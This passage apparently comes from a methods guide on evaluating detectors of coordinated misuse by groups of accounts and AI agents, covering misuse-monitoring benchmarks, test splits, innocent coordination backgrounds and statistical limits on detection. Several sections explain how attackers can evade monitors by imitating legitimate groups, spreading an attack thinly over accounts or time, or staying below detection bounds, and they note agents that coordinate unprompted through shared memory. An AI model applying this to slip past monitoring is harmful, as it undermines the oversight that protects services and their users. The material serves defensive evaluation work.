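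Even the campaigns added to real messages reflect their designers' choices. Each uses new channels with two weeks of history, whereas real operations often use much older accounts. One language model wrote all the campaign text.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) contains about 6,200 recorded conversations between a user, an AI agent and its tools. Some use 582 harmful tasks from an earlier dataset, which had split each task into 3 to 13 innocent-looking requests. A single language model, Gemma 4, wrote the agent's replies and the tools' results. Other conversations contain harmless tasks, agents that refuse, and instructions that an attacker has hidden in a tool's output.

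The benchmark's realism check tests whether it reproduces effects that other researchers have reported. One is that a monitor with memory, which reads the whole conversation so far, performs better than one that sees only the latest message. The monitor with memory had a higher AUC with all nine language models that ran both versions, by 0.033 to 0.089. With Gemma 4, the AUC rose from 0.909 to 0.961. The results from other models matter because a monitor might do unusually well on text that it wrote itself.

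This evidence is weaker than nine wins out of nine might suggest. The harmful requests come from the same dataset on which the advantage of memory was first shown, so Pramod and colleagues claim to have replicated only the direction of that advantage. They also warn that Gemma 4 had access to each task's goal when it simulated the tools' results, so it may have made the results of harmful actions look different in ways that a real tool never would, and a monitor could detect those differences.

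The labels contain assumptions too. A second language model marked the point where each agent first committed to something harmful, and monitors received credit for timing only if their first alarm came between that point and when the agent completed its goal. The Gemma 4 monitors caught up to 96% of the split-up tasks, but the best of them was on time for only about 50%. Most of the other alarms came early. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 of these early alarms and found that 18 were reactions to preparation, such as drafting a fraudulent message, which the labelling rules deliberately excluded. Someone who wants a warning during preparation would score the same monitors much higher.

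The benchmark's main gap for testing a group-level detector is that every attack happens within one conversation. Pramod and colleagues name attacks spread over several sessions or users as a next step. An evaluator could divide the existing conversations among invented accounts, but would have to decide how many accounts to use and what else those accounts do, and the incidents above show how easily such choices go wrong.

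### A grid for finding gaps

A sampling grid shows the gaps in a test set. The evaluator lists the features on which campaigns differ, divides each into a few levels and sorts the campaigns into the resulting cells. The grid below has six features, with the three incidents filled in as far as their reports allow.

| Feature | Levels | Distillation | GTG-1002 | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
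| Accounts or agents | 2–20; 21–1,000; over 1,000 | About 24,000 in three campaigns | Not stated | About 1,200 |
| Duration | Up to a day; up to a month; longer | Not stated | Not stated | At least 6 days |
| Similarity of content | Near-copies; reworded; shared goal only | Near-copies | Shared goal only | Shared goal only |
| Shared infrastructure | Visible; hidden; shared with innocent accounts too | Partly visible | Not stated | Shared with innocent agents too |
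| Goal | Influence; copying a model; intrusion | Copying a model | Intrusion | Intrusion |
| Source of coordination | An operator; the agents themselves | Operators | An operator | The agents |

Information missing from an incident report shows what an evaluator would have to guess to recreate the campaign. Anthropic's report on GTG-1002, for example, describes the attack in detail but doesn't give the number of accounts.

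These levels give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 486 cells, far more than anyone can fill. A more realistic aim is to cover every pair of levels at least once, for instance with at least one campaign that has over 1,000 accounts and lasts longer than a month. There are 120 such pairs, and twelve well-chosen campaigns can cover them all. Software testers call this pairwise testing and use it because many faults appear when just two conditions coincide. Twelve campaigns are too few to estimate recall, but a larger test set still has avoidable gaps if it leaves pairs uncovered.

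Suppose that an evaluator has 60 campaigns and sorts them by two of the features.

| Accounts | Near-copies | Reworded | Shared goal only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–20 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 20 |
| 21–1,000 | 12 | 8 | 0 | 20 |
| Over 1,000 | 18 | 2 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 34 | 16 | 10 | 60 |

The test set has 20 campaigns of each size and at least 10 of each kind of content, but it has no campaigns in which more than 20 accounts share only a goal, the category that includes the Hugging Face incident. It also has only two campaigns with more than 1,000 accounts and reworded content. The evaluator would learn very little if the detector caught both, because a detector that catches half of such campaigns would catch both a quarter of the time.

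An empty cell may mean that such attacks are impractical, that they exist but nobody has caught one, or that nobody has looked. The evaluator can search incident reports for an example and write a synthetic one if the search fails. The evaluator should report any cells that remain empty alongside the results. It also helps to add a few synthetic campaigns to cells that already hold real ones and compare detection rates. If the detector catches 90% of the real campaigns in a cell but only 50% of the synthetic ones, the two differ in a way that affects detection, and the evaluator should be wary of scores from cells that contain only synthetic campaigns.

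The *TeleTwin* campaigns show that a grid is useful and that it is easy to leave a gap in one. Antonakaki and Ioannidis varied the wording, timing, number of channels, links, period, posting rate and type of story. Covering every combination would have required 384 campaigns, and they ran 20. They tested every combination of wording and timing, then changed other features a few at a time. This was enough to expose a weakness at low posting rates. In the two campaigns where each channel pushed its story once a day, at most one of the ten channels the detector ranked most suspicious belonged to the campaign. Both campaigns used vague stories without distinctive names, so the tests don't show how the detector would perform on a slow campaign with a distinctive name.

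A grid covers only the features that evaluators thought to list. Before July 2026, few would have listed "the agents themselves" as a source of coordination. Estimating how many strategies remain unseen is a separate statistical problem.

### Splitting by campaign, actor and date

Most detectors are trained on some campaigns and are then tested on others. How the evaluator divides the campaigns determines what the score measures. The recall figures in this table are invented.

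| Split | Rule | Question answered | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| By account | Accounts go to training or test at random | Can the detector find more members of a campaign it has seen? | 95% |
| By campaign | All accounts in a campaign stay together | Can it catch another campaign, perhaps by the same people? | 85% |
| By actor | All campaigns by one actor stay together | Can it catch somebody new? | 60% |
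| By date | The detector learns only from what was known before a cut-off | Would it have worked in the following period? | 70% |

A fall from 85% to 60% would suggest that the detector has learned the habits of particular actors. In this example, the result by date lies in between because the following period includes both familiar and new actors. An evaluator with enough data can combine the last two rules by testing only on actors who first appeared after the cut-off.

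Researchers who study influence campaigns have used splits of this kind for years. In *Content-based features predict social media influence operations*, Alizadeh, Shapiro and colleagues (2020) studied Chinese, Russian and Venezuelan operations aimed at the United States. They trained and tested classifiers month by month for each operation, using only content features, and found that the classifiers worked well across periods, countries and platforms. They explained that producing propaganda on an industrial scale leaves a recognisable signal. Training a classifier on an operation's earlier months and testing it on later ones measures how well it handles new topics and accounts. But the training data comes from the same operation, so the score doesn't predict how well the classifier would detect an unfamiliar one.

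Splitting by actor depends on knowing who the actors are. If two developers buy access from the same reseller, their campaigns may share accounts, payment methods and network addresses. Putting one developer's campaigns in the training set and the other's in the test set would then leak the reseller's habits into the test. Keeping all campaigns that share a supplier in the same set is safer. Sixty campaigns by six actors give only six tests of how the detector handles a new actor, so the evaluator should report recall for each actor as well as the average.

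Synthetic campaigns should be split with the same care. The model that wrote a campaign is the closest equivalent to an actor. One model wrote everything in the benchmark of Pramod and colleagues, so no split of it can test a monitor on an unfamiliar author. Many of its conversations are also variants of one another. For example, each refusal copies the beginning of a harmful conversation up to the point where the agent declines. All variants of one original task should therefore go on the same side of the split.

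If a test splits campaigns by date, the training data should include only campaigns exposed before the cut-off, and the test data only campaigns that began after it. Suppose a campaign ran in March 2025 and the platform exposed it in January 2026. A detector built in June 2025 could not have learned from it, even though the campaign was over by then. Campaigns that run across the cut-off are best left out. Everything else in the detector, including its threshold and any language model it uses, must also predate the cut-off. GTG-1002 has been public since November 2025, so a language model trained in 2026 may have reports about it in its training data.

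Researchers can let data from after the cut-off influence their design. Antonakaki and Ioannidis built their simulation on data from before June 2025, but noticed that it generated too much discussion of the conflict only when they looked at the held-out months. They tested the correction on the earlier data and reported how they had discovered the problem. But the later months had still influenced the design, so a fully clean test of the corrected version would need data the team had not yet examined.

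## Building a test background of legitimate coordination

A test set also needs innocent groups of accounts. Accounts picked at random, the easiest source, rarely have anything to do with one another, so a detector can tell a campaign from the background just because the campaign's accounts are alike. On a real service, the same detector would flag activists, fans, the staff of one firm and any company that runs many copies of an agent.

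The choice of comparison group can greatly change a result. In *FRAUDAR*, Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016) searched Twitter for accounts involved in selling followers. They checked a sample of the followers their algorithm had flagged and judged 57% to be fraudulent, counting accounts that Twitter had suspended or that no longer existed. The share was 12% among random unflagged accounts and 25% among unflagged accounts with similar follower counts. The flagged accounts were therefore nearly five times as likely as random ones to look fraudulent, but only about twice as likely as similar ones.

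### Campaigns against real communities

*On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (Vargas, Emami and Traynor, 2020) compared ten state-linked Twitter campaigns with four innocent communities: 568 accounts from the UK Parliament, 527 from the US Congress, 818 academics and 543 random accounts. For each community, the study built six networks per day or week, linking accounts that, for example, retweeted each other or used the same hashtag within a minute. It described each network with seven statistics, such as the number of links, and trained a classifier on the resulting 42 numbers.

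When the classifier had already seen earlier weeks of the same communities, it reached an F1 of 0.98. It did much worse on campaigns and communities it had never seen. With three innocent communities for each campaign, weekly recall was 0.88 and precision 0.60; with nine, recall was 0.72 and precision 0.28. These figures imply that the classifier flagged roughly 20 to 30% of the innocent samples in both versions, so precision fell mainly because campaigns were rarer. That estimate is rough because the published scores are averages over many runs and the classifier was trained on different numbers of campaigns in the two versions.

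Vargas and colleagues then looked at the ten days on which the classifier most often mistook an innocent community for a campaign. On three of them, politicians were reacting to an event: the State of the Union address, the declaration of a national emergency and Remembrance Sunday. The other seven were quiet days, with no obvious cause for the errors. A background of legitimate coordination therefore needs both busy and quiet periods.

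The test background also needs more than four innocent communities. Vargas and colleagues reused the same four to get 15 or 18. Their classifier treated large retweet networks as a sign of innocence, which may be true of politicians and academics but not of everyone. Vargas and colleagues suggest that the academics can stand in for other people with a shared interest, such as fans of a sports team, but they didn't test this.

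### How alike independent agents are

AI agents can act alike without any contact. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested groups of four separate calls to the same model. Each call had to decide whether to join an activity that ideally a third of the group would join. When each call had its own random identifier, the group results were close to those of independent choices. When all four shared an identifier, GPT-6 Sol's groups were unanimous 91% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash's 88%, compared with about 20% for independent choices. Both models behaved as if they read the identifier as a number and joined when it fell in the lowest third of its range.

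Explicit instructions to choose at random and independently reduced unanimity only to 61% and 69%. A third model, GPT-6 Luna, was unanimous in 33% of groups with a shared identifier, so the effect varies a lot between models.

Something similar could happen when innocent agents handle the same support tickets. If four agents each act on a third of tickets and choose independently, all four will act on one ticket in 81. If they all apply the same rule to the ticket's number, they will all act on one in three. A detector that assumes independence would assign this much overlap a very low probability.

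Using models from different companies may not help much. On 64 identifiers that Ezaki and colleagues selected for the purpose, GPT-6 Sol and the Gemini models agreed in 91 to 95% of cases, against 53% expected by chance. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that models from different providers also choose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance.

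*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of simulated trading agents, separates the possible causes. It divides the unexplained part of an agent's behaviour into a component shared by its model family, a component shared by all agents in the same surroundings, and individual noise. If these have variances *M*, *S* and *N*, the correlation between two agents is

same model family: (*M* + *S*)/(*M* + *S* + *N*)

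different families: *S*/(*M* + *S* + *N*)

With invented values of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the correlations are 0.5 and 0.2. In the simulated market, the main shared influence from the surroundings was that the agents started with the same portfolios, so they ran out of cash or stock at about the same time. An evaluator can measure both effects by running innocent agents in all four combinations of same or different models and same or different inputs.

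A similarity measure also needs a fair baseline. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) claimed that language models give very similar answers to open-ended prompts. Its baseline was answers to unrelated prompts, which had a median similarity of about 0.11. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead used answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas. These answers had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of pairs passed the original paper's threshold of 0.8. The original paper's own pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some extra similarity remained above this baseline. If a provider sets a detector's threshold using unrelated conversations, the detector may flag people who only asked about the same thing.

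Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, shows that familiar signs of coordination can be unreliable for agents. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (Lu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) looked for puppet accounts there using four signals: unusual traffic, bursts of activity, duplicate content and synchronised posting. At least one of these signals flagged 66.1% of the 174,458 active agents. No labels exist to check how many were puppets. But *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) points out that an agent on a schedule posts at regular intervals, such as every four or six hours. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers gave all their Moltbook agents the same instruction file and ran each one about every 20 minutes for a week. Those agents might well have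 triggered one of the four signals, although they were part of an ordinary experiment.

Innocent agents may actually coordinate. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), agents that could write to the same store used it to coordinate, although nobody had asked them to collaborate or told them that they shared it. Two of the four agents in each test held complementary halves of a calculation. The pattern recurred in an independent replication, though one model's rate was 28 percentage points lower. A company's agents could do the same through an ordinary shared folder, and a detector that flagged this real coordination as an attack would be raising a false alarm.

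### The limit on catching a good imitation

An attacker who resembles one of these innocent groups is hard to flag without also flagging the group. Let *x* be everything the detector records about a group. Attacking groups produce *x* with probability *P*(*x*), and innocent groups with probability *Q*(*x*). The total variation distance (TV) between *P* and *Q* is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of behaviours. It is 0 if attackers behave exactly like innocent groups and 1 if their behaviours never overlap.

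A detector flags some set of behaviours, *F*. Its recall is the probability that an attacking group's behaviour is in *F*, and its false-positive rate is the same probability for an innocent group. Since TV is the largest gap for any set, the gap for *F* can't be larger:

recall − false-positive rate = *P*(*F*) − *Q*(*F*) ≤ TV

If TV is 0.05 and the provider accepts a false-positive rate of 1%, recall is at most 6%. More training data or a better classifier can't raise that limit. The limit also applies to a detector that makes some of its decisions at random, because such a detector is a mixture of deterministic ones.

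Actual recall may be far below the limit. In this invented example, TV is also 0.05.

| Similarity of the accounts | Innocent groups | Attacking groups |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 55% |
| Medium | 30% | 32% |
| High | 10% | 13% |

A detector that flags medium and high similarity catches 45% of attacks but also flags 40% of innocent groups. To keep its false positive rate at 1%, it can flag only a tenth of the groups with high similarity, so it catches 1.3% of attacks. It can catch close to 6% only if some attackers do something that innocent groups hardly ever do.

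The limit also depends on which innocent groups *Q* includes. Suppose that petition drives make up 0.5% of innocent groups and that an attacker copies them perfectly. If no other innocent groups behave that way, a detector that flags everything resembling a petition drive has 100% recall and a false-positive rate of only 0.5%, even though it flags every innocent petition drive. If *Q* includes only petition drives, TV is 0 and recall can't exceed the false-positive rate.

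Total variation distance (TV) can't be calculated exactly for real traffic, but testing a detector gives a lower bound. If a detector reaches 30% recall at a 2% false positive rate on fresh data, TV is at least about 0.28, allowing for sampling error. If every detector fails, TV may be small, or the detectors may all have missed a feature that separates the groups. Recording more about each group, such as how its accounts pay, can increase TV but never reduce it.

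### What imitation costs and what time can recover

Imitating innocent activity can slow an attack, limit its reach or make it fail. Suppose six accounts need to send 1,200 requests to break into a company's network. At ten requests a minute each, they finish in 20 minutes. If they imitate maintenance agents that send two requests an hour, they need 100 hours, and the company may fix the weakness before then. An attacker could use 1,800 accounts to finish in 20 minutes at the slower rate, but few companies have that many maintenance agents. An influence campaign reaches fewer people with the same accounts if it posts only as often as real supporters do. An attack may also need requests that are very rare in innocent work, in which case a perfect imitation can't succeed.

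The evaluator should therefore run each attack with and without the imitation, and report how often the attack achieves its goal and how often the detector catches it.

Watching a group for longer can restore some of the detector's power. Suppose each observation produces a score from a bell-shaped distribution, and attackers' scores are slightly higher on average, just enough to make the total variation distance (TV) 0.05. If the observations are independent, the best detector adds up the scores.

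| Observations | TV | Limit on recall at 1% false positives | Recall of the best detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 6% | 1.4% |
| 100 | 0.47 | 48% | 14% |
| 400 | 0.79 | 80% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 96% | 95% |

Real observations are rarely independent. The Moltbook research agents that ran every 20 minutes completed about 400 sessions each in a week, but all of them followed the same instructions, so the 400th session would give a detector much less new information than the first. Innocent groups also differ from one another in lasting ways. If one company's fleet always scores slightly higher than most groups, more observations will strengthen the false alarm instead of correcting it. If attackers imitate legitimate coordination perfectly, TV stays at 0 however much data the detector collects. Attackers can also spread their work over more accounts or more time.

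### Evidence from fraud networks and a simulated office

FRAUDAR is designed to detect attackers who disguise themselves. It uses a network that links accounts to the products they review or the people they follow. Someone who sells fake reviews uses the same accounts for many customers, which creates a dense block of links. FRAUDAR starts with the whole network, repeatedly removes the least suspicious account or product, and returns the densest set found along the way. A set's density is the total weight of its links divided by the number of accounts and products in it. A link to a product with *d* reviews has a weight of 1/log(*d* + 5), so links to popular products count for less.

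The fraudulent accounts can try to look normal by reviewing honest products as well. But this adds links only outside the block and leaves the weights inside it unchanged, so the block stays as dense as before. Hooi and colleagues prove that FRAUDAR always returns a set at least half as dense as the densest one in the network. From this they derive the largest number of links that *m* fraudulent accounts and *n* customers can have without detection:

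2(*m* + *n*) × *g* × log(*m*/λ + 5)

Here *g* is the density of the set that FRAUDAR returns, and λ is the smallest share of any customer's reviews that is fake. Hooi and colleagues set λ to 0.5, reasoning that a customer gains little from a few fake reviews among many real ones. On data from TripAdvisor, 50 fraudulent accounts with 100 to 1,000 customers would have to keep the density of links between accounts and customers below 2% to avoid detection. That is less than one fake review per customer on average, so the fraudsters could sell very few reviews.

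The bound also depends on innocent groups. If a network contains a dense block of real fans, *g* is high and more fraud can go unnoticed. Hooi and colleagues acknowledge that fraud much less dense than the densest normal blocks will probably escape detection. FRAUDAR also returns its densest set even if the network contains no fraud, so somebody still has to check whether the accounts in it are innocent.

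*Catching Loosely Synchronized Behavior in Face of Camouflage* (2018) reports that FRAUDAR is also vulnerable to fraudsters whose actions are less synchronized. *CAMERA* (2026) tested several newer methods that counter camouflage by removing links between unlike accounts. These methods did well on data from Reddit but poorly on other datasets, including one from Instagram. Resisting one kind of imitation on one network is therefore weak evidence that a detector will resist other kinds or work on other networks.

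In *HBEE* (Ferrel, 2026), simulated insiders tended to draw less suspicion from colleagues than innocent employees did. The study simulated an organisation of 100 employees, all played by the same language model, in which a single insider, rather than a coordinated group, tried to steal information. Some insiders had instructions to be cautious and unremarkable, while others had only the goal. Of the 100 runs, 95 were valid. At the chosen checkpoint, the median insider had no colleagues who suspected them, while the median innocent employee had two. The equivalent AUC is about 0.15, so a detector that ranked employees by their colleagues' suspicion would have done better with its ranking reversed.

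Ferrel describes this as the effect of an adaptive insider, but the comparison doesn't isolate adaptation. It compares 40 insiders, only 20 of whom were told to be cautious, with 20 innocent employees from separate runs that had no insider. Ferrel also presents the result as a failure of systems in which suspicion spreads between colleagues, but in every run compared, employees formed their suspicions without seeing anyone else's.

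The cautious insiders may not have been very cautious, either. Ferrel alone rated five messages from each of the 40 runs with cautious insiders on a scale of 1 to 5, and only 17 runs reached the pass mark of 3.5. Twenty of the 40 runs were outside the main comparison. Ferrel blames a crisis in the scenario that made everyone write in a fixed format. The simulated office also failed Ferrel's preset realism check, because its communication was spread far more evenly than in real company email. A repeat with a second model was still pending. A better test would compare cautious insiders with incautious ones, and both with innocent colleagues in the same runs.

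### Rare attacks and false alarms

Suppose a service has 100,000 groups a week, 10 of them malicious, and its detector has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The detector flags 8 malicious groups and about 1,000 innocent ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct. Reviewing each alarm for 15 minutes would take about 250 hours a week.

The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.008% for half the alarms to be correct. An evaluator would need to test about 37,500 independent innocent groups without a false alarm to show a rate that low with 95% confidence.

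On this service only one group in 10,000 is malicious. Campaigns are far more common than that in most tests, including the one by Brown and colleagues. In the retweet networks that *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* draws from a public dataset, campaign accounts make up 51% of the network for Spain and less than 0.1% of one for Russia. Precision from such a test doesn't carry over to a live service, but anyone can recalculate it. If *b* is the share of groups that are malicious, then

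precision = *b* × recall / (*b* × recall + (1 − *b*) × false-positive rate)

Vargas and colleagues say their classifier needs more work before deployment. Even at the lower estimate of 20% false positives, it would flag about 20,000 innocent groups a week on this service.

A second check by reviewers can remove many false alarms. If reviewers keep 90% of the correct alarms and dismiss 99% of the false ones, the 1,008 alarms shrink to about 7 correct and 10 false. This estimate assumes that the reviewers and the detector make unrelated mistakes. But a legitimate fleet of agents may look suspicious to both because its accounts are nearly identical.

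### Choosing, labelling and reporting hard innocent groups

The evaluator can start with groups that share whatever clue the detector uses.

| Innocent group | Why its accounts act alike | Where to find examples |
|---|---|---|
| A company's fleet of agents | Same model, instructions and schedule | Consenting customers, or agents the evaluator runs |
| Agents working on the same records | Same inputs | Agents the evaluator runs, with shared and separate inputs |
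| Agents with shared memory | Real but harmless coordination | Agents the evaluator runs on joint tasks |
| Petition drives and activists | Same cause, links and wording | Organisers who can confirm what happened |
| Fans and professional communities | Same events and interests | Public accounts, on busy and quiet days |
| Staff of one firm or parliament | Same employer and announcements | Public staff lists |

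The test background should include whole groups of accounts that coordinate legitimately. Control accounts matched to a campaign by hashtag and date, like those of Luceri and colleagues, are much better than a random sample. But they may be unrelated to one another, so they don't show whether a detector would flag a real group of supporters. The innocent groups should resemble the campaigns in size, period and topic. If the detector is trained on some of them, others of a different kind should appear only in the test. For each type of innocent group, the test needs a few attacks that imitate it.

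Some groups will be hard to label. An organisation might pay genuine supporters to post, or a company's agents might work together to get round a rule without harming anybody. The evaluator should write down the labelling rules before running the detector and ask separately whether the accounts coordinated and whether they were working towards harm. At least two people should label each group without knowing whether the detector flagged it. Hooi and colleagues did part of this when they mixed flagged and unflagged accounts and didn't tell the labellers which were which. The labellers used only profiles and tweets, while their detector, FRAUDAR, used only the links between accounts, so the labels and the detector relied on different evidence.

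If the labellers still disagree, the evaluator can mark the group as disputed and calculate the results twice, with disputed groups counted as innocent and then as malicious. Suppose a detector flags 40 of 50 malicious groups, 6 of 180 innocent groups and 12 of 20 disputed groups. If the disputed groups count as innocent, recall is 80% and the false-positive rate is 9%. If they count as malicious, recall is 74% and the false-positive rate is 3.3%. Leaving them out would give the detector the better figure on each measure, with 80% recall and a 3.3% false-positive rate.

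Evaluations should report false-positive rates separately for each type of legitimate group, with the number of groups tested and an estimate of how common that type is.

| Type of group | Share of innocent groups | Flagged in test | False-positive rate (95% interval) | False alarms per 100,000 innocent groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary groups | 95% | 5 of 5,000 | 0.1% (0.04–0.2%) | 95 |
| Company fleets | 4% | 16 of 200 | 8% (5–13%) | 320 |
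| Petition drives | 1% | 12 of 100 | 12% (7–20%) | 120 |
| All | 100% | | 0.5% | 535 |

The detector flags about one petition drive in eight, even though its overall false alarm rate is only 0.5%. Company fleets and petition drives make up 5% of innocent groups but receive 82% of the false alarms. If a provider decides, for instance, that no type of innocent group should have a false alarm rate above 2%, the evaluator can report recall at the threshold that achieves this.

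The provider might prefer a more lenient threshold for company fleets alone. This would reduce false alarms on those fleets but give attackers a reason to imitate them. The evaluator should therefore rerun the attacks that imitate fleets at the new threshold and report the detector's recall on them beside the lower false-positive rate.

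## Testing attacks that are spread over more accounts or more time

An attacker who can't pass for an innocent group can still make each account's share of the attack smaller by using more accounts or taking longer. If every test campaign has the same size and speed, testers can't measure how quickly recall falls when an attacker changes either one.

### Dividing a fixed amount of evidence

A simple model gives a rough idea of how spreading out an attack affects detection. Each account-day (one account's activity on one day) gets a suspicion score. Innocent scores are independent and follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. An attack that uses *n* account-days adds a total of *W* to their scores, split equally, so each score rises by *W*/*n*.

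Let *W* be 60. If one account does everything in one day, its score is about 60 and any detector will catch it. If 100 accounts share the work, each score rises by only 0.6, which is easy to miss because the highest of 100 innocent scores is typically around 2.5. A detector that uses only a group's highest score and wrongly flags 1% of innocent groups of 100 catches this attack about 9% of the time.

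Adding up the scores works much better. The sum of *n* independent scores has a standard deviation of √*n*, so the attack raises the sum by *W*/√*n* standard deviations. For the 100 accounts, that is 60/10, or 6 standard deviations. But the detector has to add up the right 100 scores. If 10,000 accounts are active that day and the detector adds up all their scores, the same attack raises the total by only 60/100, or 0.6. Slowing down also helps the attacker. If the same 100 accounts spread the attack over 25 days, the sum covers 2,500 account-days and rises by only 60/50, or 1.2.

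| Scores added up | Account-days | Rise in standard deviations | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts, one day | 10,000 | 0.6 | 4% |
| The attacking group, one day | 100 | 6 | Over 99.9% |
| The attacking group, 25 days | 2,500 | 1.2 | 13% |

In the earlier imitation example, watching a group for longer helped because each observation added the same amount of evidence. Here the total is fixed at 60, so extra days add only noise.

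### When the assumptions fail

The model assumes that the total evidence, *W*, stays the same however the attacker divides the work. In practice, each extra account may leave some evidence of its own, such as a new registration or an unusual payment. Suppose that every account-day adds 0.1 to the original 60. The rise is then (60 + 0.1*n*)/√*n*, which falls to a minimum of 4.9 at 600 account-days and is back up to 6.2 at 2,500, so an attacker who spreads the work too thinly becomes easier to catch. But if a harmful request leaves less evidence when it is split into pieces, *W* shrinks as the attacker divides the work, and recall falls faster than in the table. An evaluator can check whether *W* stays the same by spreading the same attack over different numbers of account-days and comparing the total scores.

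Independence between scores matters more as groups grow. If every pair of scores in a group has a correlation of 0.05, the standard deviation of the sum of 100 scores is about 24 instead of 10, and the rise shrinks from 6 standard deviations to 2.5. For 2,500 account-days, it shrinks from 1.2 to 0.1.

Linking errors also weaken detection. If the detector splits the 100 accounts into four groups of 25, each group's total rises by only 15, with a standard deviation of 5, so the rise is 3 standard deviations. The rise is also 3 standard deviations if the detector finds all 100 accounts but groups them with 300 innocent ones. The detector also can't find the group by picking the most suspicious accounts, because among 10,000 innocent accounts, the 100 highest scores add up to about 267, far more than the attack's 60. The link has to come from something other than the scores, such as a common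 target. *Fingerprinting Tooling used for SSH Compromisation Attempts* suggests linking attacks on login servers by the software they use, since people who spread an attack over many machines probably run the same software on all of them because that is simpler and cheaper.

### Detecting an attack without linking its accounts

A detector that can't link the accounts may still be able to detect that an attack is under way somewhere. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) studies the general problem of how to detect that a few of many scores are slightly too high. One intended use was finding secret radio transmissions that raise the power on a few unknown frequencies.

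They consider *n* independent scores from the same bell curve as above. In an attack, a fraction *n*^(−β) of the scores rises by √(2*r* log *n*), where log is the natural logarithm. A larger β makes the raised scores rarer, and a larger *r* makes them higher. For β between ½ and 1, the detection boundary is

*r* = β − ½, if β is at most ¾

*r* = (1 − √(1 − β))², if β is above ¾

As *n* grows, the error rate of the best possible test approaches zero above the boundary and that of guessing below it. Summing all the scores fails throughout this range because too few of them are raised. A test based on the highest score needs *r* to exceed (1 − √(1 − β))² for every β. It is therefore as good as any other test when raised scores are very rare, but it misses some detectable attacks when β is below ¾.

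The method that Donoho and Jin recommend, higher criticism, takes its name from a story the statistician John Tukey told his students. A young psychologist is proud that 11 of 250 tests were significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague remarks that chance alone would produce 12.5. Higher criticism makes this comparison at many significance levels and keeps the most striking result:

HC = largest value of √*n* × (*F*(*α*) − *α*)/√(*α*(1 − *α*))

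Here *F*(*α*) is the fraction of scores that are significant at level *α*. Donoho and Jin prove that, for large enough *n*, the statistic detects everything above the boundary even when β and *r* are unknown.

Suppose a service has a million account-days, and 250 of them belong to an attack and score 2.4 higher than they otherwise would. The attack raises the sum of all the scores by 0.6 standard deviations. A test based on the highest score, with a 1% false-positive rate, detects the attack about 16% of the time. About 32 innocent account-days score above 4, and the attack adds about 14 more, a rise of 2.4 standard deviations. Counting moderately high scores is therefore far more informative than using either the sum or the maximum.

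The theory is about very large *n*, and a million isn't large enough for it to be exact. The boundary for this example is a rise of about 1.7 per score, but even at 2.4 the attack could easily go undetected. Scores from real accounts are also likely to be correlated, and *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) cites later work on versions for that case. Still, an evaluator can use the boundary to interpret a detector's misses. A better way of combining the same scores might catch attacks well above the boundary, but to catch those below it, the provider needs more informative scores or some way to link the accounts.

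Detecting an attack this way doesn't identify the attackers. In the example, about 46 account-days score above 4, and most of them come from innocent accounts. Donoho and Jin describe conditions under which a test can show that some scores are raised but not which ones. A provider in that position could start an investigation, but it couldn't fairly close accounts. The evaluator should therefore report separately how often the detector detects an attack and how many of the attacking accounts it identifies.

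### The square-root law

Another theory describes how much an attacker can do while remaining hidden. In *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) imagine Alice sending Bob a radio message while a warden, Willie, listens for signs of a transmission. Both Bob and Willie receive her signal mixed with random noise. Alice can send about √*n* bits in *n* uses of the channel while Willie's tests do little better than guessing. If she sends more, then as *n* grows, either Willie becomes almost certain to detect her or Bob can't reliably read the message.

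The proof uses the same limit on detection as in the discussion of imitation, with the total variation distance (TV) now taken between what Willie hears when Alice is silent and when she transmits. If Alice transmits with power *P* and Willie's noise has power σ², then for small *P*

TV ≤ (*P*/2σ²) × √(*n*/2)

With *P* at 1% of the noise, TV is at most 0.05 after 200 uses, but this limit rises to 0.5 after 20,000. To keep the limit constant, Alice has to scale her power as 1/√*n*. Each use then carries less, but the total she can send still grows with √*n*.

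The model of account-days behaves in the same way. If an attacker accepts a rise of 1 standard deviation, the total evidence over *n* account-days can reach √*n*, which is 10 for 100 account-days and 100 for 10,000. If evidence is proportional to harm, an attacker with a hundred times as many account-days can therefore do about ten times as much harm at the same risk. The harm per account-day falls to about a tenth, so the attacker needs ever more accounts or time for each additional unit of harm.

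The square root law applies to AI services only by analogy. Bash and colleagues assume independent noise and let Alice and Bob share a secret code, while Willie knows everything else about their method. In *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (2015), Wang, Wornell and Zheng prove the law for a wider class of channels, provided that Alice can't mix other signals to match the statistics of silence. An attacker who can imitate innocent groups perfectly breaks the equivalent condition. *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019) describes an exception for messages hidden in the timing of data in a queue, where a sender with a long enough secret key can keep up a constant rate. Evaluators can use the law to choose a range of sizes and durations to test, but they should measure how recall changes rather than assume it will follow the square root.

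### Slow attacks on login servers

Attackers were dividing their work long before they had language models. *Low, slow, distributed SSH username brute forcing* (Haugsness, 2008) reported that one server received 216 login attempts in 32 hours, 138 of them from unique addresses and never more than 20 in an hour. Many servers ran programs that blocked an address after several failed logins, and the attacker was evidently trying to stay below their limits.

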